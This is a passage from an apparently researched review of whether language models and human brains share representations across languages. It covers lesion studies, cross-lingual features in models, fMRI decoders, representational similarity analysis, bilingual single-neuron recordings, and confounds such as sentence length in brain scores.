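One of two experiments that Cui and colleagues suggest is to vary the size of the lesion, for example from 0.01 to 1 percent of the weights, and see whether brain scores fall gradually along with the model's ability to predict text or drop at a different lesion size.

The second is to match the damage. Researchers could remove random weights until surprisal rises as much as it does after a core lesion, which would take far more than 1 percent of the weights, and then compare the two models' brain scores. If the scores were equal, the core weights would matter for brain prediction only because they keep the model working. If the core lesion lowered the scores more, it would have removed something that matters specifically for predicting brain responses. Damaging a single critical weight would be another useful comparison, because it ruins the model's predictions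 but leaves almost every weight unchanged. Merlin and Toneva's shuffled brain recordings served a similar purpose.

### Lesions for a single language

Removing the language-specific weights avoids much of this difficulty because the model still works. In Mistral-8B, each lesion lowered the brain score most for listeners of the matching language. Removing the English-specific or French-specific weights affected English and French listeners more than Chinese listeners, and removing the Chinese-specific weights had weaker effects on the other two groups. All these effects were smaller than those of the core lesion.

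This is stronger evidence than the core result because the three lesions act as controls for one another. Each removes the same number of weights, so a general loss of quality would affect the three groups similarly whichever set was missing. The last row of the table above shows a similar pattern without brain data. Removing weights important only for Russian more than tripled LLaMA-2's perplexity in Russian and more than doubled it in Ukrainian, a closely related language, but barely changed it in Arabic or Spanish.

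The damage can also affect how well a model performs tasks in a language. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Arabic-specific weights from LLaMA-2, its accuracy on a set of Arabic exam questions fell from 25.6 to 1.5 percent. This was partly because the model became much more likely to choose option A, which was never the right answer in that set. When they removed the Vietnamese-specific weights instead, it scored 26.7 percent on the same questions.

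Cui and colleagues infer from their results that the brain also has localized specializations for particular languages within a largely shared system. Their design cannot show this because every Chinese listener heard only Chinese, so the language of the text and the language of the listener always change together. A model without its Chinese-specific weights represents Chinese text badly, so it will predict the brain responses of people who heard that text less well, even if all brains process all languages in the same way.

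The maps that Cui and colleagues use to locate these specializations add another difficulty. For each voxel, they compute a language processing index,

$$\text{LPI} = \frac{T_{\text{target}} - \overline{T}_{\text{others}}}{T_{\text{target}} + \overline{T}_{\text{others}} + \epsilon}$$

where $T_{\text{target}}$ measures how reliably the lesion for one language lowers the score, $\overline{T}_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the other two languages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before this, they rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. A voxel with values of 1.0 and 0.2 gets an index of 0.67, and so does a voxel with values of 0.1 and 0.02. The index therefore does not measure the size of an effect. They keep only voxels where the effect for the target language is significant, which removes the worst cases, but the small scattered patches in their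 maps are also what noise in a ratio would produce.

Each of these comparisons sets an intact model against a damaged one for listeners of a single language, with a regression fitted to those same listeners, so none of them tests transfer. Differences between scanners and translations matter less in this design. But a drop in encoding performance in all three groups after a core lesion does not show that the groups' brains have anything in common, because a model that can't process text will predict each group's brain activity poorly.

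Combining lesions with prediction transfer would separate the effect of the text's language from that of the listener's. Researchers could remove a model's English-specific weights, use the model to predict brain responses to an English text, and compare the predictions with the responses of Chinese listeners who heard the same passage. If the lesion lowered prediction scores by the same proportion for Chinese and English listeners, the damage would be in how the model represents English, and there would be no reason to assume that the brain has regions specialized for English.

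### Features that several languages use

Researchers can also look directly for shared components inside a model. A common method is to train a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity with only a few of the second network's units active at a time. These units, called features, each tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns or words about heat, whereas single neurons in the original model often respond to several unrelated things.

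*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces which features lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer when it is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It describes three groups of features, which represent the word "small", the request for an opposite, and the language of the prompt. The first two groups are largely the same in all three languages. Of the 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation. The 27 exclude features classed as language-specific, so 20 out of 27 is not the share of the whole computation that the languages have in common.

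The researchers tested whether these features do what their labels suggest by replacing them. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The synonym features had to be six times as active as normal for this to work. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These interventions show that the features can have these effects, but the model may also rely on other routes.

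They also measured sharing more broadly by counting the features active in both a paragraph and its translation, then dividing by the number active in either. If the English version activates 100 features, the French version activates 100, and 50 of these are the same, the overlap is 50 / 150, or one third. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to each language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for pairs such as English and Chinese, which don't share a writing system, though two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

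The overlap also grows with the length of the text. This might be an artefact, since longer texts give unrelated features more chances to become active. To check, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from the same team, compared single sentences from the beginning and end of English and French paragraphs. Translated sentences shared more features at the end of a paragraph than at the beginning, and unrelated sentences shared fewer. This suggests that the model needs some context before it fully represents the meaning. An encoding study that embedded each sentence on its own would probably underestimate how much a multilingual model shares.

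### Shared grammar

Languages share meaning more easily than grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations of grammar in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a classifier to detect the property from the activity of the model's middle layer, then found the 32 features that influenced the classifier most.

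Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so balanced training text does not seem necessary for languages to share features.

Brinkmann and colleagues then disabled every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average performance of Llama 3's classifiers fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Disabling only the quarter of these features that the most languages shared lowered it to 67 percent, so a small number of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. These lesions are much smaller than Cui and colleagues' and change features with a known function. But Brinkmann and colleagues did not disable an equal number of influential features specific to one language. Removing any of the most influential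 features should hurt a classifier, so the experiment shows that the shared ones matter, but not how much more they matter than the others.

They also raised the activity of a single feature while the model translated between English, German and French. This often turned a present-tense sentence into the past tense or a plural into a singular, and rarely changed other properties. For some properties, one feature was not enough, and pushing the activity far above its normal range sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. A component can therefore carry information about grammar that the model hardly uses, and the same may be true of the embedding values that predict brain responses.

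How researchers train the second network could affect how much sharing they find. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English text. If it learned few features for Finnish, for example, Finnish sentences would have to activate features learned from English, and the overlap would look larger than it is. The researchers checked that their network reconstructs the model's activity well in other languages, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

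### Parts that remain specific to a language

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided this bias by training both their language models and the networks that read them. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, and trained the second network on equal amounts of each language. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted how often it was active in each language and computed

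$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $l$. They scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was much the same whatever the share of English in the training data, and a model trained on no English also showed it, with a peak at layers five and six. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space comes from the architecture, not from the dominance of one language. Their four-layer models did not show the pattern, so depth also seems to matter.

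The circuits for predicting function words such as articles remained mostly specific to each language, while those for content words ran through shared features in the middle layers. Near the end of the model, a small set of very active features depended on the language of the text, and the researchers could change them to suppress one language and substitute another. Tokenization also made processing differ between languages. Although the researchers had built their tokenizer from equal amounts of text in all five languages, it often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the model used its first few layers to reassemble. Guo and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why the best layer for predicting brain responses comes later in Chinese.

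A shared space can also favour one language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" were often connected more directly to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional language-specific features. The Anthropic researchers describe English as the model's default output, but do not think the model translates everything into English first.

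These results matter for the lesion study because Cui and colleagues took all their embeddings from the last layer, where models are most language-specific. This fits the separate clusters they found for English, Chinese and French in the intact Qwen2.5-7B. Puzzlingly, removing the weights that the languages supposedly share made those clusters overlap. The simplest explanation is that a broken network produces similar output whatever the input. Repeating the lesions with embeddings from the middle layers would test the shared weights where representations are most alike across languages.

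### How the shared space forms during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied when sharing across languages appears during training. They used 26 versions saved during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. In each version, they tested whether a concept taken from some languages could be inserted into another.

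In one of their examples, the researchers record the model's internal activity while it translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, and average the recordings. They then prompt the model to translate "seelik", Estonian for "skirt", into French, and replace the activity at "seelik" with this average from a chosen layer onwards. If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", the average must still represent the concept of a mill although it mixes several languages, and the model must be able to express that concept in French, which was not used in the recordings.

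Körner and colleagues used 256 pairs of nouns and counted a success only if the model produced the whole expected word, a stricter test than that of Zhou and colleagues, who counted any rise in the right word's probability. From early in training, inserting the averaged concept usually worked at least as well as asking the model for the translation directly. Körner and colleagues had expected that the model might first learn a separate representation for each language and merge them later. But representations from English alone, which made up half of the training text at that stage, did not emerge clearly earlier.

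"Early" is relative, however, because training ran to 4 trillion tokens. If the saved versions are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart. According to the finding discussed in connection with LLaMA-2, brain scores level off after 2 to 8 billion tokens. If that holds for EuroLLM, the shared space could form, and any accompanying rise in brain scores could end, before the first saved version.

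Inserting a concept improved translation into English most, into Chinese less and into Russian least, which is also the order of how much training text each language had. Körner and colleagues suggest that languages with less text are less closely connected to the shared space. Translation of languages such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers switched from translated texts paired mainly with English to texts paired across many languages. They also raised the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34 percent at the same point, so the improvement could have come from either change.

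Native speakers checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent gains did not come from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Asked directly, the model answered "avocado", but with the inserted concept it answered "attorney", which the test counted as correct. Averaging over many languages removes a double meaning that exists only in French. The method therefore favours the senses that languages share, and it probably overstates how similar their vocabularies are inside the model. It also covers only nouns translated one at a time, and Harrasse and colleagues' results suggest that function words would transfer less well.

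### What brain recordings add

Brain recordings are an indirect way to find out whether a model shares features between languages. A researcher can read every value inside a model without noise, run the same sentence through it in any language, and change a single feature to see the effect. A transfer score also depends on the listeners, the scanner and the regression, any of which could be the reason for a low score.

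Brain recordings can show which of the shared features correspond to activity in people's brains. A model may share features between languages that have nothing to do with how people understand a story, such as a feature for a word's position in the text. Features that respond to the story's content seem more likely to predict the brain responses of listeners in several languages, but only brain data can confirm this. Features are most widely shared in the middle layers, which also predict brain responses best in most studies. This suggests a connection, but middle layers differ from the others in many ways, so the sharing may not explain the better predictions.

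To test this, researchers could use the features instead of the embeddings as the columns of an encoding model. They could sort the features into shared and language-specific groups by Harrasse and colleagues' score, then use variance partitioning to measure what each group adds within a language. Weight transfer would then depend on the shared group almost by definition. A feature active only in English text is zero throughout the Chinese text, so its English weight contributes nothing to the predictions for Chinese listeners.

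The researchers could then leave out one group of shared features at a time, such as those for people or for past tense, and see whether the brain scores fall for English, Chinese and French listeners alike. This milder form of lesion study removes columns from the regression and leaves the language model intact, so a broken model could not be the cause of a lower score.

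## Decoding text across languages and comparing the geometry of responses

An encoding model predicts brain activity from text, and a decoder is built to recover the text from the activity. In October 2026, Yi Guo, Yong Hu and colleagues (a different group from Guo, Wu and Yiu) trained decoders on brain activity from people who had heard one language and tested them on people who had heard another. Their paper, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, also examines whether brain responses to different parts of a story relate to one another in the same way in each language.

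They used four existing sets of recordings from a total of 227 people. The largest is the Little Prince set, with 112 people. The others come from Chen's six Chinese-English readers, 12 Mandarin speakers who each listened to about five hours of news, and 97 native French speakers in Geneva. The Geneva group heard 12 passages of *Alice in Wonderland* in French, each about 18 seconds long, and 79 of them also heard 12 in English.

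### From fMRI to text

A decoder for several languages needs a target that is similar across them. Guo, Hu and colleagues chose layer 20 of BLOOM-1.1B, a small language model trained on 46 languages, as the target. For each token of the story (a word or part of one), this layer gives a vector that reflects the token and the text just before it. The decoder learns to predict that vector from the brain recording.

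The decoder's input is the activity at 59,412 points on the surface of the cortex, taken at seven moments between 0 and 12 seconds after the token began. A linear map, fitted separately for each person, reduces the 59,412 numbers to 256 and accounts for some of the differences between brains. The rest of the network is the same for every person and language. It combines the seven moments and outputs a vector in BLOOM's space. As in Negi and colleagues' fine-tuning, the training rewards predictions that resemble the right vector more than the vectors of other tokens.

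BLOOM then writes the text one token at a time, and the brain data choose among its suggestions. For each of the 12 best texts so far, BLOOM lists the 96 most probable next tokens. The program computes the layer-20 vector $\tilde{y}_i$ that each candidate would have and compares it with the vector $\hat{y}_i$ predicted from the brain. The score of a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\hat{y}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

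and the 12 highest-scoring texts go on to the next step. Suppose the text so far is "He looked up at the" and the brain data predict the vector (0.8, 0.6). If BLOOM proposes "stars", with the vector (0.6, 0.8), and "road", with (1, 0), the cosines are 0.96 and 0.80, and "stars" wins. If the true word was "lamp" and BLOOM did not list it, no brain signal could bring it into the text.

The decoder also starts with the number of tokens and the time each one began, which come from the transcript rather than from BLOOM or the brain. Someone decoding the speech of a patient who can't talk would not have this information.

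### How much the text generator supplies

BLOOM can write fluent sentences without any brain data, so a decoded text will always resemble the original to some extent. To estimate how much, Guo, Hu and colleagues generated 200 texts for each test passage by the same procedure, but with a random number in place of each cosine. They expressed the decoder's scores in standard deviations above the average score of these texts. They show the results only in plots, so the clearest numbers come from an earlier version of the decoder, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested on 159 people and four languages in *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*.

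The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the decoded text into the true one, divided by the length of the true one. It was close to 0.80 in all four datasets, or about eight corrections for every ten words. They also compared the meaning of the two texts by embedding both with a separate multilingual model and taking the cosine similarity, which was above 0.70 for the Little Prince recordings. One text decoded from fMRI had a similarity of 0.742 and a word error rate of 0.895, so a text can score well on meaning even if it needs about nine corrections for every ten words. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder recovers approximate meaning and not exact words.

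Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline because unrelated texts rarely score near zero. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), reports a comparison of three decoders that reconstruct English sentences from one listener's magnetoencephalography recordings. The researchers who ran the comparison also fed each decoder noise instead of brain signals.

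| Decoder | Similarity with brain signals | Similarity with noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Semantics2Text | 0.830 | 0.819 | 192.5% |
| BrainECHO | 0.828 | 0.825 | 101.8% |
| Word-aligned decoder | 0.820 | 0.794 | 87.1% |

The similarity measure differs from the one Guo, Dong and colleagues used but has the same problem, since a score of 0.83 is barely above the 0.82 that noise gives. The decoder with the lowest similarity gains the most from the brain signals and makes the fewest word errors. The survey reports word error rates of 95 to 97 percent for three fMRI decoders tested on recordings of English stories. The lower rate of Guo, Dong and colleagues may be partly due to their text generator, BLOOM, which they had trained further on news and stories, the same kinds of material their listeners heard.

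Counting standard deviations above a baseline solves part of the problem. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, call raw similarity values "somewhat arbitrary" and report that their decoders scored 16 to 23 standard deviations above text written without brain data. But this measures how certain the effect is, not how good the text is. If texts written without brain data average 0.819 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a score of 0.830 is 5.5 standard deviations higher, although few readers would notice the difference.

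Guo, Hu and colleagues used a baseline that chooses at random among 96 candidates. This gives less coherent text than BLOOM would write by itself, so a decoder could beat it merely by choosing consistently. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the decoder is trained normally and then given noise with the same scale and variance as the recordings. The decoder can still return vectors typical of the stories it learned from, so this baseline includes everything it has learned about the material. Some earlier models did no better on real recordings than on noise.

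Brain data can make decoded text worse. *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) compares decoded Chinese text with 200 texts that a language model generated using brain data only to estimate the number of characters. A neural network decoder scored higher than these texts for every listener on every measure, but a linear decoder scored lower for some listeners and measures.

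### Testing the decoder on another language

Guo, Hu and colleagues tested transfer between English, Chinese and French in all six directions. A decoder trained on English listeners has no linear map fitted to a Chinese listener, so they applied every English listener's map to the Chinese listener's activity and averaged the resulting vectors. This works only if the same point on the cortex has roughly the same function in different people. For Chen's readers, they could use each person's own map, fitted in one language and tested in the other.

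The decoders generalised to a language without training on any brain data from it. They were trained on the first eight runs of *The Little Prince* and tested on the ninth, so they had not seen translations of the test sentences. As in weight transfer, success depends on the language model as well as the listeners.

BLOOM's vectors are not fully independent of language. Guo, Dong and colleagues found that the vectors predicted from the brain formed separate clusters for English, Chinese, French and Dutch, and that a classifier could use them to identify which language a person had heard. Some of this separation may come from differences in the recordings, since the Dutch data were all electroencephalography and the three Little Prince groups were scanned in different countries. Scores dropped sharply when the generator wrote in a language other than the one the person had heard. The researchers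 attribute the drop to word-by-word decoding, which fails when word order differs.

A more practical test is whether brain data from other languages help when a language has few recordings. Guo, Dong and colleagues discarded 60 percent of each Little Prince listener's training data, then divided the resulting similarity score by the score they got with all the data.

| Listeners | Reduced data only | With other listeners of the same language | With listeners of the other two languages |
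|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Foreign data gave about half the gain of same-language data. This was true for French listeners even though there were 84 foreign listeners to learn from and only 27 other French ones. Discarding most of the data caused only a small loss to begin with, probably because much of the similarity score does not depend on the brain.

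The 2026 study also found gains from adding data from other languages to two, four or six runs of the target language. Part of the gain could come from training on more fMRI data of any kind. A control with shuffled recordings, like Merlin and Toneva's, would test this.

The Geneva recordings allow a test without a text generator. Guo, Hu and colleagues applied the decoder trained on Chinese listeners to *The Little Prince* to French speakers hearing *Alice*, and averaged the predicted vectors over each passage. They then ranked the twelve passages by how well their BLOOM vectors matched the prediction. If the right passage comes third, it ranks above nine of the other eleven and scores 0.82; guessing would average 0.5. They used an untrained network of the same design as a control. This is better evidence of transfer than the generated text, because language, listeners, book and laboratory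 all differ between training and test, and no language model fills in missing words.

### Comparing tables of distances

Unlike transfer of any kind, representational similarity analysis doesn't need any point-by-point match between the two groups' brains. It measures how much each group's responses differ from one another, then compares these differences across groups.

Take four events in *The Little Prince*: the prince tends his rose, he tames the fox, the king gives orders and the pilot repairs his plane. For each pair of events, the distance is one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, so similar patterns are close. Suppose the distances come out as follows, with their ranks in brackets:

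| Pair of events | English listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and fox | 0.3 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| King and plane | 0.5 (2) | 0.4 (2) |
| Fox and king | 0.6 (3) | 0.6 (4) |
| Rose and king | 0.7 (4) | 0.5 (3) |
| Fox and plane | 0.8 (5) | 0.7 (5) |
| Rose and plane | 0.9 (6) | 0.8 (6) |

The agreement between the two columns is their rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

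where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. Only two pairs change places, each by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. At no point did the calculation compare an English listener's voxel with a Chinese listener's. The events could activate quite different voxels in the two groups and the result would be the same.

Guo, Hu and colleagues chose 24 sentences from each run, evenly spaced about 26 seconds apart, which gives 276 pairwise distances. They averaged the distance tables of all listeners to each language and compared the averages across languages, both for the whole cortex and for small patches of it. The averages agreed for all three pairs of languages, and individual listeners' tables also agreed with the group averages for other languages.

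In a second, stricter analysis, the researchers used published ratings of English words to score each sentence for how concrete it is, how much it concerns social life and how emotionally arousing it is. For each property, they subtracted the average brain activity pattern for the lowest-scoring third of sentences from that for the highest-scoring third. The difference gives a direction in the space of brain activity, such as from abstract to concrete. These directions were more parallel between listeners to one language and listeners to the other two than directions computed from randomly grouped sentences. Because this comparison uses the same cortical points in different people, it shows some similarity in the patterns themselves as well as in the distances between them.

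The tables could agree for reasons other than meaning. Scanner signals drift slowly, so two sentences heard a minute apart tend to produce more similar patterns than two heard eight minutes apart, and the sentences come in the same order in every language. The main significance test shuffled the sentences, which destroys this time structure along with the meaning. Shifting the sequence and wrapping it round, as Nastase recommended for the 21-language study, preserves the time structure. The researchers used that test when they repeated the analysis within windows of 30 consecutive sentences, and the agreement persisted throughout the story. Sentence length could also make the tables agree, because a short sentence gives a noisier pattern, which will be far from every other pattern, and its translation is usually short too.

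### From sensory to association cortex

For each place $v$ on the cortex, Guo, Hu and colleagues averaged the agreement over the three pairs of languages:

$$g(v) = \frac{\rho_{\text{CN,EN}}(v) + \rho_{\text{CN,FR}}(v) + \rho_{\text{EN,FR}}(v)}{3}$$

Across 400 regions, this map had a correlation of 0.80 with the principal functional gradient, a standard ordering of the cortex that earlier researchers derived from which areas are active together. The gradient runs from areas for movement and the senses to the default-mode network. Agreement between languages therefore rises from sensory and movement areas towards association areas, which combine information from many sources.

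Some of this rise probably comes from the task. Lying still and listening to a story barely engages the visual and motor areas, so the tables for those areas are mostly noise, which does not agree across languages. The auditory cortex is the one sensory area that the story drives directly. The researchers looked up the 5 percent of regions with the highest agreement in a database of published brain studies and found stronger links to hearing, speech and language than for the top 5 percent of the functional gradient, so agreement does not simply peak at the default-mode end. They also adjusted for how reliable each region's table is within a language, since a region whose table differs between two halves of the English listeners cannot match the Chinese table either.

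Regions with more agreement between languages also gave better transfer. Guo, Hu and colleagues blanked out all regions but one and tested whether the decoder could still match two passages to the right recordings. Accuracy rose with the region's agreement. They also fitted ordinary encoding models, with BLOOM embeddings averaged over each sentence, and tested them across languages. These models transferred better in the thirds of the cortex with more agreement.

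The decoding result is better tested than the link between agreement and encoding accuracy. The decoder was tested on the ninth run, while the map of agreement came from the first eight. The encoding models were tested on each of the nine runs in turn, so eight of their test runs had also helped to define the three groups of regions. A region that happened to respond alike in all three groups of listeners during those runs would score high on both agreement and encoding accuracy. Even with separate data the two measures should be related, because each depends on how consistently a region responds to the story across listeners. The link to encoding accuracy is a useful check that the distances matter for prediction, but it is weak evidence that shared geometry causes the transfer.

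### Single cells in English-Spanish bilinguals

In fMRI, many different arrangements of cells could produce the same preserved pattern of distances. A team at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University recorded the cells directly, in a study published in *Cell* in 2026. They studied four people with epilepsy whose doctors had to place electrodes in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure known mainly for its role in memory. All four had learned English and Spanish by about the age of five and used both daily, according to *The tower that never fell*, the lead author's own account (Yan, 2026). An earlier study, *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task*, had recorded from the hippocampus while Spanish-English bilinguals judged whether they had seen a word before.

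The four patients listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in the two languages. Two of them also read 99 matched phrases aloud and held conversations with native speakers, according to *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons and described each one's tuning, or which kinds of words made it fire more.

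Only a few percent of neurons responded alike to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most had largely different tuning in the two languages. But the distances between words, measured across all the neurons together, were preserved. If the responses to "cat" and "dog" were close, so were those to "gato" and "perro". Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* adds that this held even when the researchers left out the neurons that responded alike to translations.

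A rotation explains how both findings can be true, as it does for the separately trained language models that a Procrustes fit can align. Imagine two neurons and four words, with each neuron's firing measured relative to its own average:

| Word | English: neuron A, neuron B | Spanish: neuron A, neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| cat / gato | 2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| door / puerta | −2, 1 | −1, −2 |
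| key / llave | −2, −1 | 1, −2 |

Neuron A separates animals from objects in English but not in Spanish. Its responses in the two languages have zero correlation, and so do neuron B's. The Spanish points are the English points rotated by 90 degrees, so the six distances between pairs of words are the same in both languages. For example, dog and cat are 2 apart, and dog and key are 4.47 apart.

Dolan reports that the researchers could use such a rotation to predict the neurons' response to a Spanish word they had left out. The same cells contributed most to the distances in English and in Spanish, so the languages share cells but use them along different directions. The team suggests that this keeps the two languages from interfering with each other. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the study's preprint, reports that multilingual BERT also has shared distances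 and different directions. According to Yan, the model's distances also reflect spelling, as with "universe" and "universo", while the brain's seem to depend more on meaning.

Four people is a very small sample, and English and Spanish are related. One patient was under general anaesthesia and had already lost part of a temporal lobe to surgery. That patient's data largely matched the others', which is puzzling if the distances reflect understanding of the story. The hippocampus is outside the language network. The researchers do not know whether people who learn a second language late show the same pattern.

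### Many thousands of cells in one voxel

An fMRI voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, which could hide an arrangement like the one in the example. If a voxel contained only neurons A and B and recorded their sum, its responses would be 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the English words and 1, 3, −3 and −1 to the Spanish ones. Dog and key would be 6 apart, the furthest of any English pair, but perro and llave would be only 2 apart, so the voxel would lose the distances that the cells preserve. A pattern across hundreds of voxels loses less of this information, because each voxel sums a different group of cells. When fMRI does show similar distances across languages, the distances may therefore match even more closely in the cells than in the scans.

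Pooling can also produce strong agreement between languages when single cells agree only weakly. Suppose 2 percent of the variance in each cell's tuning is common to both languages and to all the cells in the voxel, and the rest varies at random across cells and languages. A single cell's tuning would then correlate at 0.02 across languages. Because the random parts cancel when cells are summed, the formula for averaging voxels in the 21-language study gives a correlation of 0.67 for the sum of 100 cells and 0.995 for the sum of 10,000. The 81 percent agreement between the English and Chinese maps of Chen's readers is thus compatible with cells that mostly respond differently in the two languages. It shows that neighbouring cells share some preference across the two languages, but not how large that preference is in any one cell.

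The cortex and the hippocampus may also differ. If voxels in the cortex changed their preferences between languages as much as the hippocampal cells did, English weights would fail on Chinese embeddings even with distances intact, but in Chen's readers they worked. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports a similar result from electrodes on the surface of the brain, which, like voxels, pool many cells. In eight Spanish-English bilinguals, responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the languages at 64 of 67 electrodes. The electrodes measured tuning to sounds, not meanings, so the result doesn't show whether single cells in the cortex keep their preferences for meaning when the language changes.

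## What a high brain score can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence for transfer between languages consists of brain scores. Any property that varies with both the embeddings and the recording can raise a brain score, and translation preserves some of these properties. A long English sentence usually becomes a long Chinese one, and the first sentence of a passage stays first. An encoding model that had learned only sentence length and position could therefore pass a cross-language test. Researchers have measured the influence of such simple properties most carefully in English, using the recordings behind one of the field's best-known results.

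### Training and testing on the same passage

That result comes from *The neural architecture of language* (2021), in which Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 models. GPT-2 XL, a causal model with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. In one dataset it explained all the variance that was not due to noise. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

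*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the same three datasets. In the main one, ten people read 627 sentences, grouped into passages of three or four, and each sentence has one brain response. In the second, five people with electrodes on the brain read single sentences. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

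Schrimpf's group had assigned sentences to the training and test data at random. Most test sentences therefore had neighbours from the same passage in the training data, and neighbouring recordings resemble each other for reasons that need not involve the text. Suppose each passage shifts a voxel's signal by a random amount with variance 1, and each sentence adds independent noise with variance 1. A predictor that simply gives a test sentence the average response to the other three sentences in its passage will correlate with the recording at

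$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times \tfrac{4}{3}}} \approx 0.61$$

without using a single word of the text. If the researcher holds out whole passages, this predictor has nothing to average and scores zero.

Feghhi and colleagues built features that exploit this resemblance. The features have similar values for neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated values for sentences in different passages, and they contain no linguistic information. With random splits, these features predicted the reading data better than GPT-2 XL did. They accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the two reading experiments and 63 percent in the other. On the stories, they explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

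Random splits also made the first and last layers of GPT-2 XL look like the best predictors of the reading data, whereas the middle layers predicted it best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so a researcher who used random splits would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers predict best.

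Slow drift in the scanner's signal is only one reason neighbours resemble each other. The preprocessing had already removed slow drifts, and sentences in one passage also share a topic. In a fuller reanalysis published in 2026, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues say that part of what their language-free features predict is probably linguistic. Random splits make it impossible to tell how much. Zada and colleagues, like Guo, Wu and Yiu, avoided this problem by holding out whole runs of *The Little Prince*.

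### Sentence length, position and what remained

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and tested how much variance simple features could explain. The table gives the share of variance explained in the two reading experiments. From the third row on, each row adds features to those in the row above.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
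| Sentence length and position in the passage | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Plus static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Plus word senses and sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| Plus GPT-2 XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

They also calculated, for each voxel, how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL the simpler features could explain too. Length and position covered 39 percent in the first experiment and 61 percent in the second. Adding static word embeddings raised this to 81 and 90 percent, and adding word senses and sentence structure raised it to 90 and 98 percent, leaving about 10 and 2 percent that only the language model explained. But the structure features come from GPT-2 XL itself, averaged over sentences with the same grammar and different words, so the contribution of context is better measured against the static embeddings. Measured that way, it is 19 percent in the first experiment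 and 10 percent in the second.

If a translation keeps the length and position of each sentence, 40 to 60% of what GPT-2 XL explains in these recordings could carry over to another language without any shared meaning. The same risk applies to a continuous story, though the proportion may be quite different.

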